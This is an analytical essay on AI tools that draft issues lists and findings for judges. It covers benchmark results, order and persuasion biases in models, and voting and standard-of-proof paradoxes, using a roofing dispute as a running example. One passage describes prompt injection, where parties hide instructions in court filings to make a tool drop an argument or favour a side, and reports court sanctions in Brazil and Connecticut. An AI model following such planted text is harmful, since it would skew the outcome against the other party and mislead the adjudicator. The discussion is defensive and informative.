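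The findings of fact make this task much easier than the one in LexIssue. Suppose the judge in the roof case has already found that the roofer offered to take £15,000, that the homeowner accepted, that the roofer left a gap around the chimney, and that the rain came in there. Those findings answer issues 1 and 4 and nearly answer issue 3. They also show what the judge thought worth deciding. A tool that prepares a list before the hearing has no findings to work from.

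Hu and colleagues also score more generously, giving half a mark for a partial match. If the overly general question in the roof example, "What price must the homeowner pay?", earned half a mark as a loose version of issue 2, the same list would score 0.78 instead of 0.67.

Because the models write a full draft, ChJGBench also shows how well they resolve the issues. These are the scores on civil cases:

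| Model | Issues | Statutes cited | Reasoning | Result of the claims | Sums awarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 0.826 | 0.216 | 0.650 | 0.741 | 0.734 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.814 | 0.442 | 0.722 | 0.780 | 0.747 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.812 | 0.595 | 0.657 | 0.828 | 0.758 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.761 | 0.465 | 0.635 | 0.800 | 0.747 |

Qwen3-Max was the best of the nine models tested at finding civil issues and one of the worst at citing the statutes the court had applied. A good issues list is therefore weak evidence that the draft findings beneath it are sound. The scores for sums of money also need careful reading, because a wrong figure earns partial credit for being close. If the correct award in the roof case were £9,000, a draft that left out the price cut and put the award at £12,000 would score 0.75, about the same as these models' averages.

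Hu and colleagues could not rule out that the models had been trained on some of these public judgments. The same doubt applies to LexIssue, which draws on the same national database.

Pawar and colleagues tested DRAssist on the last step, predicting the winner. Its accuracy needs to be compared with that of always picking the same side. In 104 Indian motor insurance disputes, the best version picked the winner 80% of the time, while always picking the customer would have been right 66% of the time. In 351 disputes over internet domain names, the margin was smaller, at 73% against 67% for always picking the complainant. The models were small and are now old, so these scores are a poor guide to current tools.

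### Draft findings from a real trial record

After a trial about a Texas election law, Judge Rodriguez tried something closer to a judge's actual work. The trial had about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. The judge asked Merlin, a document-search tool, for findings on one part of the case, a challenge to limits on paid canvassing near postal ballots. Rodriguez had already published findings on that challenge, written without AI, and kept them out of the tool's files.

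Merlin used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 1,685 summaries covering the whole collection, and then a 12-page draft based on them. Only two or three pages were relevant. The rest discussed other parts of the law and organisations that were no longer in the case. Witnesses had often spoken about several provisions in one answer, without saying which legal claim their evidence supported, and the model had not separated the provisions.

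For a second attempt, Rodriguez named the provision, the parties and the factual questions to cover, and asked for citations to the testimony. The new ten-page draft gave specific, accurate examples, such as a teachers' union that had replaced much of its canvassing with texts and phone calls. The draft improved largely because the judge had in effect supplied the issues list. The judge also asked for conclusions "showing how" the law had limited the organisations' speech, which assumed that it had, so the draft did not test whether the tool could weigh the evidence on that point itself.

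### Newer models

All of these tests used models that are now well behind the best. The GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash models tested in LexIssue date from 2025, and there seem to be no published LexIssue scores for their successors. The closest recent results come from other legal tasks. *NitiBench+* (2026) includes GPT-6.1, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.1, but it tests answers to questions about Thai law, whereas a tool that drafts an issues list has to identify the questions itself.

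*GPBam* (2026) is more informative because it tests models on writing complete legal opinions on German public-law exam problems, which requires working out what questions the facts raise. Claude Opus 5 scored 76.42 out of 100 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 67.10, while the median of the 32 models was 30.2. The third-best model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 43.77. It had scored slightly higher than GPT-5.2 on LexIssue's basic task, so the best current models would probably beat GPT-5.2's 0.542 by a wide margin. It is harder to guess how far they would improve on Gemini-3-Flash's 0.715. Exam problems have settled facts, so a model that does well on them may still struggle to work out from two sets of pleadings what the parties disagree about.

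## What kinds of error do these tools make?

Two tools with the same F1 score can make different errors, and some errors cause far more trouble at a hearing than others. Each row below gives one type of error as it might appear in a list for the roof case:

| Error | Faulty line | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving an issue out | The list goes from "Did the parties agree by text message to reduce the price?" straight to "Was the work below standard?" | Issue 2, whether the agreement bound the roofer, is missing |
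| Inventing an issue | "Did the roofer finish the work by the agreed date?" | Neither side has mentioned a date |
| Merging two issues | "Did the roofer's poor work cause the leak?" | Whether the work was poor and whether it caused the leak are separate questions |
| Putting the burden of proof on the wrong side | "Did a storm cause the leak? Burden of proof: roofer" | The homeowner must prove that poor work caused the leak |
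| Stating a disputed fact as agreed | "The parties agreed by text message on £15,000. Did that agreement bind the roofer?" | The roofer denies that they agreed |
| Forcing an unusual case into a standard pattern | "Did the homeowner order a change to the work, and what was the change worth?" | The parties changed the price, if anything, and never the work |

Some of these lines could change the award. Leaving out issue 2 could cost the roofer £3,000, and a misplaced burden of proof could cost more. Suppose the adjudicator can't tell from the evidence whether poor work or the storm caused the leak. The homeowner has the burden of proof, so they should lose that point and pay in full for the roof, but the faulty list puts the burden on the roofer, who would lose £6,000.

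The merged question is risky because evidence on one half can seem to answer both. An adjudicator who hears that the roofer fixed one row of tiles badly may answer "yes" without asking whether the water came in there. An invented issue mostly wastes time, since both sides may look for documents about a completion date that nobody relies on. It could also prompt a homeowner without a lawyer to start complaining about lateness.

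A tool can turn a disputed fact into an agreed one by leaving out who said it. The homeowner's defence says that the parties agreed on £15,000, a summary drops the words "the homeowner says", and the next step treats the rest as background. Issue 1 then disappears from the roof list as well, and the homeowner's version is left as agreed fact. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026), which deals with police use of language models, describes a similar risk with witness statements. Without a proper record of the instructions given to the model, a court may ask whether a generated statement contains the police officer's version of events or the witness's.

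The standard-pattern error is most likely in cases that resemble a common type of dispute. Customers often order extra work during a building job, so a store of standard questions for building disputes would probably include one about changes to the work. A price cut after the work is finished is less common, and the tool may list the standard question instead of one about the price cut. In LexIssue, retrieving standard issues raised the average scores, but an average can rise even if the few unusual cases get worse.

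### What a reader can notice from the list alone

The merged question is the easiest to catch, because a careful reader can see that it combines two questions. A lawyer may also notice the misplaced burden of proof if the list states which party bears it. But "the roofer says it was a storm, so the roofer must prove it" sounds reasonable, and a reader has to know that the homeowner is claiming the repair cost to see the mistake.

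The invented date and the supposedly agreed price look like ordinary entries. A reader would have to open the pleadings to find the mistake, unless the list contradicts itself by giving the agreement as a fact in one line and as a question in another. The standard-pattern line may even look more professional than the correct one, since it resembles lines the reader has seen in other building cases. Still, each of these errors appears in a written sentence, so the adjudicator can follow any link to its source and check whether the papers support it.

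An adjudicator can't find a missing issue by checking the tool's output, because every line may be correct and the links to sources cover only what the output includes. The adjudicator has to read the pleadings and work out the issues independently, which is the work the tool was meant to save.

Knowledge of the law helps with some omissions. An experienced English judge might notice that issue 2 is missing from the list, because the question arises whenever someone promises to accept less than the agreed price. But if the roofer had also pleaded that an aerial fitter walked on the new tiles, and the tool had dropped that point, knowing the law wouldn't help the judge notice. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, warn that a summary can leave out facts that count against one side and still appear balanced. They didn't measure how often such summaries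 mislead readers.

### The order of the documents

Several studies suggest why such errors might favour one side, although none had a model list the issues in a case. The studies that used legal material examined persuasion, the order of evidence in criminal cases and the role given to the model. The others used news or product reviews, so their relevance to issues lists is an inference.

A claim usually comes before the defence in a court file, so the order in which a tool reads documents is a possible source of error. In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) tested the effect of order using 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, one supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash received each set in all six possible orders and wrote a short overview each time, with instructions to be neutral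 and represent all sides fairly. Software then compared each overview with each of the three articles.

The overviews were closest in meaning to whichever article came first, whatever its stance. Whether an article came second or third made no difference. Position had a modest effect, accounting for about 4% to 7% of the variation in the similarity scores. Ma found no significant effect on two other measures, shared wording and factual support. If the result carries over to pleadings, the issues list would reflect the roofer's claim, which comes first, slightly more than the homeowner's defence. The result doesn't show that the tool would drop any of the homeowner's issues.

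Summaries of a single document can show a similar lean, towards its beginning. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four older, mostly small models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. They found that 5.94% of the summaries were closer in meaning to the first third of the source than to the middle third by more than a set margin. There may therefore be some risk that a tool will miss or underplay a point that a party first raises on page 20 of a long defence.

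Order can also work the other way. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, used six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one passage of evidence suggesting guilt and one suggesting innocence. They swapped the passages and asked two OpenAI models to rate the defendant's guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty), running 720 trials for each model and set of instructions. In about half the trials, the model also had to give an interim rating after the first passage. The comparison figures for people come from an earlier experiment on the same cases, with Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and lay people:

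| | Evidence of guilt first | Evidence of guilt last | Gap | Gap with an interim rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| People | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 | 1.77 |

Evidence presented last counted for more. GPT-4o was at least as sensitive to order as the people were, while the newer GPT-5.2 was much less sensitive. This is encouraging for current models, which are newer still, but two models from one company are weak evidence of a trend.

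Many drafting tools work in stages. A tool that produces a provisional assessment of the claim before it processes the defence is doing something similar to giving an interim rating, which more than doubled a small gap with GPT-5.2. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully took only 0.32 points off an average gap of about 1.5, and no instruction reliably removed the effect from either model.

Ma's model gave more weight to the first document when writing a summary, while the models in the Polish cases gave more weight to the last when judging guilt. The different tasks probably explain the different results. An issues list is closer to a summary and a proposed finding is closer to a judgement, so a tool given the claim first and the defence last could lean towards the claim when it lists the issues and towards the defence when it drafts the findings.

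### The better-argued side

Parties rarely argue equally well. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026), an Irish study, measured how much differences in the quality of argument affect language models' decisions in legal cases. It used 15 real appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote arguments for both sides. Then 20 model set-ups, some of them the same model with different settings, decided the cases in 24,000 test runs, using the facts, the central legal question and one argument per side.

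Each advocate model appeared on either side at random, so each would have won about half the time if the quality of the argument made no difference. The stronger advocate won 58–71% of the time on average, depending on which model decided. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

Some of this is appropriate, because a judge ought to respond to a better argument, but it is hard to say how much is too much. Suttle (2026) points out in *Judge Dread?*, an article for the Law Society of Ireland's magazine, that nobody knows whether these models are easier to persuade than human judges, since finding out would mean experimenting on judges. The appeals were also chosen for being hard, and advocacy should matter less in a case with a clear answer.

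Some evidence suggests that the models were responding to qualities that lawyers don't value. Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates which of two arguments for the same side would be more likely to persuade a judge. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest, as the deciding models did, but neither put GPT-4o last, although the deciding models consistently found it the least persuasive. The evidence is weak, because the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs.

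A model that resists persuasion isn't necessarily a good judge. By the study's main measure, GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was the least persuadable set-up. But when the researchers swapped the order of the two sides and their arguments in a follow-up test, its answer changed in 58% of trials, about as often as if it had chosen at random. It probably resisted persuasion because it couldn't tell the arguments apart.

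The larger models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI changed their answers in 11–18% of the swapped trials. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate, 11%, but its answer also differed from its usual one in 8–11% of runs that included no arguments.

The models in the study decided legal cases but did not list the issues in them. Any effect on an issues list would have to come through which questions the tool selects and how it words them. If the homeowner has a lawyer and the roofer wrote the claim without one, the tool might turn the homeowner's points into clear issues and treat the roofer's objection to the price cut as a grievance. The study did not test how tools select or word issues.

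### Tone and role

Summaries can also change the tone of what they summarise. Alessa and colleagues had another model label each source and its summary as positive, neutral or negative. The two labels differed in 21.86% of cases, ranging from 14.5% to 34.5% depending on the model and the material. Most shifts were into or out of neutral. Shifts between positive and negative occurred in no more than 4% of any model's summaries. Some apparent shifts may be labelling mistakes.

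Adjudicators often want an issues list to be more neutral than the pleadings. If the defence says that "filthy water poured onto the children's beds", the list should probably say that the roof leaks. A tool causes problems when it tones down only one side's language or makes neutral material sound worse. In the news interviews, 7–9% of summaries turned a neutral source negative. The same error with a pleading might change "the tiles moved" to "the tiles failed", though this extrapolates from interviews and old models to a different kind of document.

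The role given to the model also matters. Cho and colleagues had two models summarise 200 rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half criminal and half private law. Each model summarised every ruling with no role, as a judge, and as the lawyer for each side, which in criminal cases meant the prosecutor and the defence lawyer.

When the models wrote summaries as lawyers, they left out more of the facts in the ruling than when they wrote as judges. Length doesn't explain the difference, at least for OpenAI's o1, whose defence summaries averaged 670 words, against 380 when it wrote as a judge in criminal cases. Three people with Swiss legal training checked ten of the cases and saw the same pattern.

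It is less clear whether the summaries written in a lawyer's role also selected facts that helped their side. An automatic count found only a slight tilt in the defence summaries, which included a few percentage points more of the favourable facts than of the unfavourable ones. The summaries written without a role had a similar or slightly larger tilt. Human readers, however, judged that all of o1's defence summaries favoured the defence, compared with fewer than a fifth of its prosecution summaries. Much of the slant they noticed may come from emphasis and wording, which an adjudicator would miss by checking only whether each fact was present.

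The models were partly following their instructions, which for the lawyers' roles were to produce arguments that supported the client. A court would have no reason to give its tool such a role. But Cho and colleagues suggest that a model might infer a role from earlier exchanges with its user, and a judge can also imply one by accident. Judge Rodriguez did so by asking Merlin for conclusions "showing how" a law had limited speech. The Swiss material is legal, but it consists of judgments, in which a court has already settled the facts. Pleadings contain two competing accounts, which gives a model more room to favour one.

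### How parties may write for the tool

Once parties know or suspect that a tool will process their papers first, they have a reason to tailor their writing to it. Much of this would be legitimate, since lawyers have long tried to make a judge's work easy.

A party can gain an advantage by writing sentences that are easy to quote. Some tools select exact passages before they write a finding, and they tend to pick sentences that make sense on their own. Suppose the homeowner writes, "The roofer agreed by text message to reduce the price to £15,000", and the roofer answers, "That was never what I meant, as the other messages make clear." The homeowner's sentence makes clear who agreed to what. The roofer's reply is hard to understand without the surrounding text, so the tool may not select it.

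A party could also benefit from repeating an assertion. The Los Angeles tool for checking debt claims sometimes gives the model only four pages from which to answer a question. In the roof case, if the homeowner asserted the price cut on four pages, a tool like that might give the model only those pages and leave out the roofer's denial. A long pleading also contains more assertions for the other side to answer. If a roofer without a lawyer missed a few, they might be listed as agreed facts.

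The evidence that longer arguments win is mixed. Suttle and Lillis counted the separate points in each argument and found that the advocate who made more points won more often in 15 of their 20 set-ups. The difference was statistically significant in only eight of the 20, and in three of those eight the advocate with fewer points won more often. Gemini 3 Pro picked the side with more points only 43–45% of the time, while Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, did so 57–59% of the time. A party that pads its pleading without knowing which model the court uses might therefore hurt its own case.

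Before filing, a law firm could run several drafts through a model similar to the tribunal's and submit the one that produces the most helpful issues list. The American Arbitration Association's Resolution Simulator, which analyses a dispute before anyone files a case, could serve a similar purpose. A phrase that sways one widely used model could work in thousands of cases, whereas human judges differ from one another and parties can't rehearse in front of them. Such testing would also favour parties who can pay for it, adding to the advantage that Suttle expects the best advocates to have.

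Someone can also plant text in a document to steer the tool, which security specialists call prompt injection. A language model receives both its instructions and the case papers as text, so it may follow a sentence in a party's document as an instruction instead of summarising it. The sentence may be in a part of the file that a person reading the page would never see.

Brazil's National Council of Justice (Conselho Nacional de Justiça), which oversees most of the country's courts, treats this as a current threat. Its *Nota Técnica N. 2635739 de 09 de junho de 2026* (2026) explains that planted text can distort a summary, remove a relevant argument or favour one side. Filters on the tool's output can block confidential data or forbidden phrases, but they are less effective against a subtle change of meaning, because the summary may still look impartial. If the homeowner's planted text made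 the tool leave out issue 2, the adjudicator would see the same list as if the tool had missed it by mistake.

Courts have already punished attempts to manipulate AI tools with hidden instructions. Tavares (2026) described recent cases in three Brazilian states in *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais*. Sofia (2026) reported in *Justiça dos EUA cita caso brasileiro sobre tentativa de manipular inteligência artificial* that a Brazilian court fined lawyers 84,000 reais for hiding instructions in a court document, and that an American court later cited the ruling. By October 2026, a justice of Brazil's Supreme Court had fined a defence lawyer 5,000 reais for prompt injection, according to Maia (2026) in *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection*.

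In another case, a Brazilian labour court's own AI tool detected the hidden text, according to *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor. Known cases are a poor guide to how often the technique works, because they include only the attempts that somebody caught.

A party may try to manipulate an AI tool even when the court doesn't use one. The OECD's *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026) describes an American litigant who hid instructions in filings to a court that does not use AI. Where courts don't tell parties whether a tool will read their filings, some people who want to influence one will plant instructions on a guess.

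## How can an accurate list of issues still change who wins?

An accurate issues list can still favour one side. Two lawyers can divide the same dispute into different questions, both faithful to the pleadings, and the winner may depend on which list the adjudicator uses. On a panel, this can happen because of how the members count their votes. When an adjudicator sits alone, it can happen because of the standard of proof, the amount of detail in the list or the order of the evidence.

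### Voting on each issue or on the outcome

Suppose three arbitrators hear the roof case. The homeowner owes the full £18,000 only if the price stood (no binding agreement reduced it) and the work was sound (poor work did not cause the leak). The arbitrators disagree:

| | Did the price stand? | Was the work sound? | Is the full £18,000 due? | Sum this member would award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrator A | Yes | Yes | Yes | £18,000 |
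| Arbitrator B | Yes | No | No | £12,000 |
| Arbitrator C | No | Yes | No | £15,000 |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 | |

If the panel votes issue by issue, the roofer wins both questions and receives £18,000. If it votes on whether the full sum is due, the roofer loses 1 to 2. The panel would then have to settle on a smaller sum, probably £15,000, since two members would award at least that much and two would award no more. The roofer therefore receives about £3,000 more under issue-by-issue voting, although each arbitrator has reasoned consistently and both issues are correct.

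Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, call this the doctrinal paradox. Their example is a contract claim that succeeds only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. They note that the two methods usually give the same result, because the results differ only when the members' views split in a particular way. With three members and two issues, six of the 64 possible combinations of answers produce the paradox. If all 64 were equally likely, the paradox would affect about 9% of panels. But real members hear the same evidence and talk to each other, so the true rate could be quite different.

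The paradox can also occur in reverse. *Courts as Multivocal Group Agents* (Rich and Knowlton, 2025) retells a hypothetical appeal in which a convicted defendant argues that the police forced a confession and that the court chose the jury improperly. Either ground would be enough to win. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third rejects both. The defendant loses each issue 1 to 2, even though two of the three judges believe the trial was unfair.

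Separate votes can therefore help a party who needs to win every issue and harm a party who needs to win only one. They never do the reverse, because a majority of members who accept the whole claim must also accept each part of it.

The paradox can be proved logically, so it doesn't depend on any weakness in the people voting. Real judges produce similar splits. The legal scholar David Cohen identified eleven US Supreme Court decisions before 2010 in which the votes implied that a precedent was good law and applied to the case, but that the court should not uphold it.

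A tool can trigger the paradox only if several adjudicators decide the case and vote on each issue in its list. The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator leaves the award to one human arbitrator, so the paradox can't arise there. It could arise in the Michigan Supreme Court, which has seven justices and a contract for Learned Hand's software, if the justices voted separately on each issue the software listed.

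### Why another voting rule doesn't solve it

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. They considered a group that must answer at least two separate questions and also say whether the answer to both is yes. They then set three conditions for a voting rule:

- It must work for any combination of opinions, as long as each member's own answers are complete and consistent.
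- It must count every member equally.
- It must treat every question alike, so that the group's answer to each one depends only on the members' answers to that question.

No rule that meets all three conditions can guarantee the group a complete and consistent set of answers. Requiring a two-thirds majority, for example, doesn't help.

A panel therefore has to give something up. The members can talk until a single majority agrees on everything, but they may not succeed. They can let the presiding member decide, which gives up equality among the members. Or they can vote only on certain basic questions and derive the rest logically. A panel does this when it votes on an issues list and works out the award from the answers. The choice of basic questions then matters a great deal, and an AI tool that writes the list would be making that choice.

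With three issues, separate votes can even produce a result nobody wants. List and Pettit imagine three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety device. They agree that the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different point, so all three oppose the sacrifice, yet each point passes 2 to 1.

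### One question or two

A panel can also reach a different answer if someone changes the questions it votes on. *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2016) gives the example of a central bank chair who wants the board to conclude that prices will rise but knows that most members disagree. The chair replaces that question with two others, whether the economy will grow and whether growth would make prices rise. Different majorities say yes to each, and the two answers together imply that prices will rise.

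The price cut in the roof case offers a similar choice. The sound list has one issue on whether the parties agreed to £15,000 and another on whether that agreement bound the roofer. A lawyer could reasonably combine them and ask whether the parties made a binding agreement to reduce the price. Suppose another panel divides like this:

| | Did the parties agree on £15,000? | Would such an agreement bind the roofer? | Did they make a binding agreement? |
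|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrator A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arbitrator B | Yes | No | No |
| Arbitrator C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

If the work was sound, asking two separate questions leads to an award of £15,000, and asking a single question leads to £18,000. In this case the homeowner needs every answer to be yes, and so gains from separate questions.

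The result also depends on whether arbitrator C votes on the second question. C thinks the parties never agreed, so C might say the question doesn't arise. The vote would then be a 1–1 tie, and the panel would need a rule for such cases, which issues lists rarely include.

The choice of questions can change the result even if nobody intends it to. Dietrich leaves open why the person who sets the questions might want to change the result, and whether that person has a vote. A tool could change the result by merging overlapping questions, or by copying the level of detail in its store of standard issues. Dietrich also shows that almost all the voting methods researchers have proposed can be manipulated through the choice of questions, though to different degrees.

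### How a panel might choose its method

A panel has no formula for deciding which vote should count. Kornhauser and Sager point out that when three friends choose a restaurant, only their final choices matter, and they don't need to vote on whether good food is more important than a short walk. But judges' reasons count too, because judges answer questions that have better and worse answers by a standard outside themselves.

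Kornhauser and Sager concluded in *The One and the Many* (1993) that neither method is always better. They proposed that the judges discuss the conflict openly and hold a "metavote" on which method to use, considering factors such as how serious the consequences are and whether the issues are independent. The judges can do this only if someone notices the conflict. If each arbitrator in the roof case answered only the questions on the tool's list, the panel might never learn that two of its members opposed the full award.

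Rich and Knowlton argue that the paradox is less of a threat to courts than to other groups, because many courts publish separate opinions. The outcome settles the case, but the judges' views on each issue stay on record and can shape later law. Some courts, such as Italy's, do not publish disagreements among their judges. Separate opinions also do little to help the roofer, who receives a single sum whichever opinions the panel publishes.

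Working through the issues one at a time also has advantages. Bonnefon (2009), reviewing earlier research in *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox*, reports that juries that first agreed on the facts worked more carefully and were more satisfied with their discussion than juries that began with the verdict. In another experiment, people whose side had lost were more willing to accept the result after an element-by-element discussion.

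Bonnefon's own experiments suggest that the wording of the questions can influence which method people prefer. In the first, 260 people in France saw seven experts' opinions of an employee. Four experts thought the employee was competent and four thought the employee was motivated, but only two thought both. Under separate votes, the employee was therefore "competent and motivated", and 61% of participants accepted that result. When they later saw the same pattern of answers with "incompetent" and "unmotivated" in place of the original words, only 45% accepted the result of the separate votes.

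In a second experiment, 244 other people judged whether an employee was competent *or* motivated. They were again more willing to accept a favourable conclusion than an unfavourable one, this time by 13 points. Everyone saw the positive version first, so the order may have contributed to the difference.

An earlier experiment with 1,092 people found that preferences also depend on what is at stake. Bonnefon (2007), in *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?*, asked them how a company's seven administrators should decide whether to move an employee to a new job. The share who preferred separate votes ranged from 35% in one version where nobody wanted the job to 52% in one where the job was highly desirable. The participants seem to have leaned towards the method that was kinder to the employee.

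In the roof case, a tool could phrase the same issue as "Was the work sound?" or "Was the work defective?" Bonnefon's participants were ordinary people judging how others should count votes, so a panel of arbitrators might respond differently.

### When two probable facts make an improbable claim

An adjudicator who sits alone can face a problem with the standard of proof that is similar to the doctrinal paradox, though the paradox itself doesn't arise. To recover the £6,000 repair cost, the homeowner must prove that the roofer's work fell below the required standard (issue 3) and that the poor work caused the leak (issue 4). Suppose the parties agree on the cost, and the adjudicator puts the probability of each point at 0.7. Each point meets the civil standard because it is more likely than not.

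If the two points are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which is just below one half. Evidence scholars call this the conjunction problem. It means that two accurate lists could lead to different awards:

| Questions on the list | Adjudicator's estimate | Repair cost deducted |
|---|---|---|
| Issues 3 and 4 | 0.7 for each | £6,000 |
| Issues 3 and 4, then "Is it more likely than not that both are true?" | 0.49 for both together | Nothing |

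The gap grows with the number of elements. If the elements are independent and each has a probability of 0.7, the joint probability is 0.34 for three elements and 0.24 for four. For the whole claim to reach 0.5, each element would need a probability of about 0.71 if there were two elements, and about 0.84 if there were four.

American law generally lets a claimant win by proving each element separately. *Common Sense on Standards of Proof* (Clermont, 2018) gives an example in which one element has a probability of 0.70 and another has a probability of 0.60. The claimant wins under American law, but American law professors would supposedly say the claimant should lose because the product of the two probabilities is 0.42.

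### How evidence scholars reply

*The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings* (Schwartz and Sober, 2017) argues that the conjunction problem has little practical importance. According to the summary in *Paradoxes and Probabilities* (Irvine, 2024), Schwartz and Sober found that most American jurisdictions don't require a jury to find for the claimant merely because each element meets the standard of proof, as the claim as a whole must also meet it. They add that the elements of a claim usually depend on each other, so simply multiplying their probabilities is wrong.

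In the roof case, a surveyor might find a gap around the chimney and water stains directly beneath it. If the gap is due to poor work, that work very probably caused the leak. If the probability of poor work is 0.7, and the probability that poor work would have caused the leak is 0.95, the probability of both is about 0.67, and the homeowner should win on either list.

The wording of issue 4 already allows for this connection, because the question is whether, *if* the work was poor, it caused the leak. An adjudicator who answers 0.7 has already taken the connection into account, so the joint probability is still 0.49. Dependence between the facts makes the problem rarer, but doesn't remove it when the joint probability is still below one half after the adjudicator has allowed for that dependence.

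Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo argue that the adjudicator instead compares the two sides' explanations and chooses the better one, an approach they call relative plausibility. Callen (2018), in *Spotting a Preponderance*, quotes an earlier statement of the idea, that "the question is the relative plausibility of the parties' cases". If the adjudicator gave the homeowner's account of the leak a probability of 0.49, the storm 0.30 and some unknown cause 0.21, the homeowner would win.

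This fits the way people often talk about a trial, but it is harder to reconcile with the burden of proof. An adjudicator who thinks the homeowner's account is slightly more likely to be wrong than right would still have to accept it. The theory is still debated. In *Clarifying relative plausibility*, Allen and Pardo reply to twenty published commentaries on their theory, including criticism about the conjunction problem.

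In *Conjunction of Evidence and Multivalent Logic* (2014), Clermont instead proposes using a logic in which a statement can be partly true. Two statements together are then as strong as the weaker one, so elements at 0.70 and 0.60 combine to 0.60 and the claimant wins. An adjudicator who followed this rule would reach the same result with or without the extra question. But the rule treats a claim with ten elements at 0.60 the same as a claim with one, which is hard to accept if 0.60 means the probability that an element is true.

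Irvine also describes Dale Nance's proposal to adjust the required probability to the consequences of a verdict, so that a party would need stronger proof when more is at stake. Under this proposal, an issues list would need to show how strong the proof of each claim must be, as well as who must supply it.

### Why a finer list gives a party more places to fail

In practice, each extra question gives the party with the burden of proof another chance to lose, although the conjunction problem makes separate questions seem to favor that party.

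This wouldn't matter if adjudicators were perfectly consistent. Anyone who thinks it 60% likely that poor work caused the leak must think it at least 60% likely that the work was poor, so a claim that deserves to pass as a whole also passes in each part. But people don't always judge probabilities consistently. An adjudicator might find the homeowner's account convincing overall, then reach an item about the standard of the roofing work and see that no witness dealt with it directly.

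Suppose the homeowner has a 10% chance of wrongly losing each issue, because a document is missing or the adjudicator misreads one. If these mistakes are independent, a good claim has an 81% chance of succeeding when it depends on two issues and a 59% chance when it depends on five. A tool that broke issue 3 into separate questions about the tiles, the chimney and the gutters could make such a mistake more likely, especially if the adjudicator expected the homeowner to prove all three when one would be enough.

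Dividing a case into more separate questions therefore tends to help a party with fairly good proof on every point and to hurt a party whose evidence is strong overall but weak on one point.

### What lay people do with several elements

In one study by Irvine, 766 people recruited online read about a buyer who sued the seller of a house for fraud over a plumbing problem. One group was told that the buyer had to prove two elements, and the other was told four. In the first group, 75% found for the buyer, compared with 74% in the second. The strength of the evidence had a much larger effect, with 94% finding for the buyer when it was strong and 55% when it was weak.

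Doubling the number of elements made no visible difference, so the study doesn't support the fear that more claims always fail when the list is longer. But the participants gave an overall verdict as well as a view on each element. An adjudicator who derives the result from the answers on the list may behave differently.

In another study, Irvine gave 251 people the probabilities for two elements in each of twelve short cases. In four cases, each probability was above 50% but their product was below 50% (for example, 70% and 70% give 49%). Of the participants, 68% found for the buyer in all four of these cases and 9% in none of them.

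Only 21 of the 251 mainly multiplied the two figures to reach an overall probability. Another 139 came closest to averaging them. Averaging could give the list another way to affect the outcome, because a strong element can make up for a weak one. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 average 0.65, which looks like a win even though the second element has failed. Irvine suggests that adding an almost certain element might raise people's estimates of the whole claim. If adjudicators also average, a tool could strengthen the homeowner's case by listing an extra point that the homeowner can easily prove.

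Instructions may not correct this. In a smaller study, Irvine told one group that the buyer must win if every element was more probably true than not, and gave a second group instructions that left room to reject the claim. In the first group, 57% found for the buyer, compared with 54% in the second. The study had only 93 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect.

Irvine also describes a 1990 mock trial in which some participants used a special verdict form, on which they answered questions about the separate elements before making the overall decision. The form made no difference to who won, but those who used it awarded higher damages. The participants in all these studies were lay people. Lawyers and judges have more practice with elements, but that doesn't show they multiply probabilities.

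### When one possibility gets more detail

Even with the same number of issues, a list can describe one explanation more fully than another. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler set out a theory of why this matters in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge the probability of a description of an event, and that a description seems more likely when it spells out the ways in which the event could happen. In their model, each description has a degree of support in the person's mind:

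Judged probability of A rather than B = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

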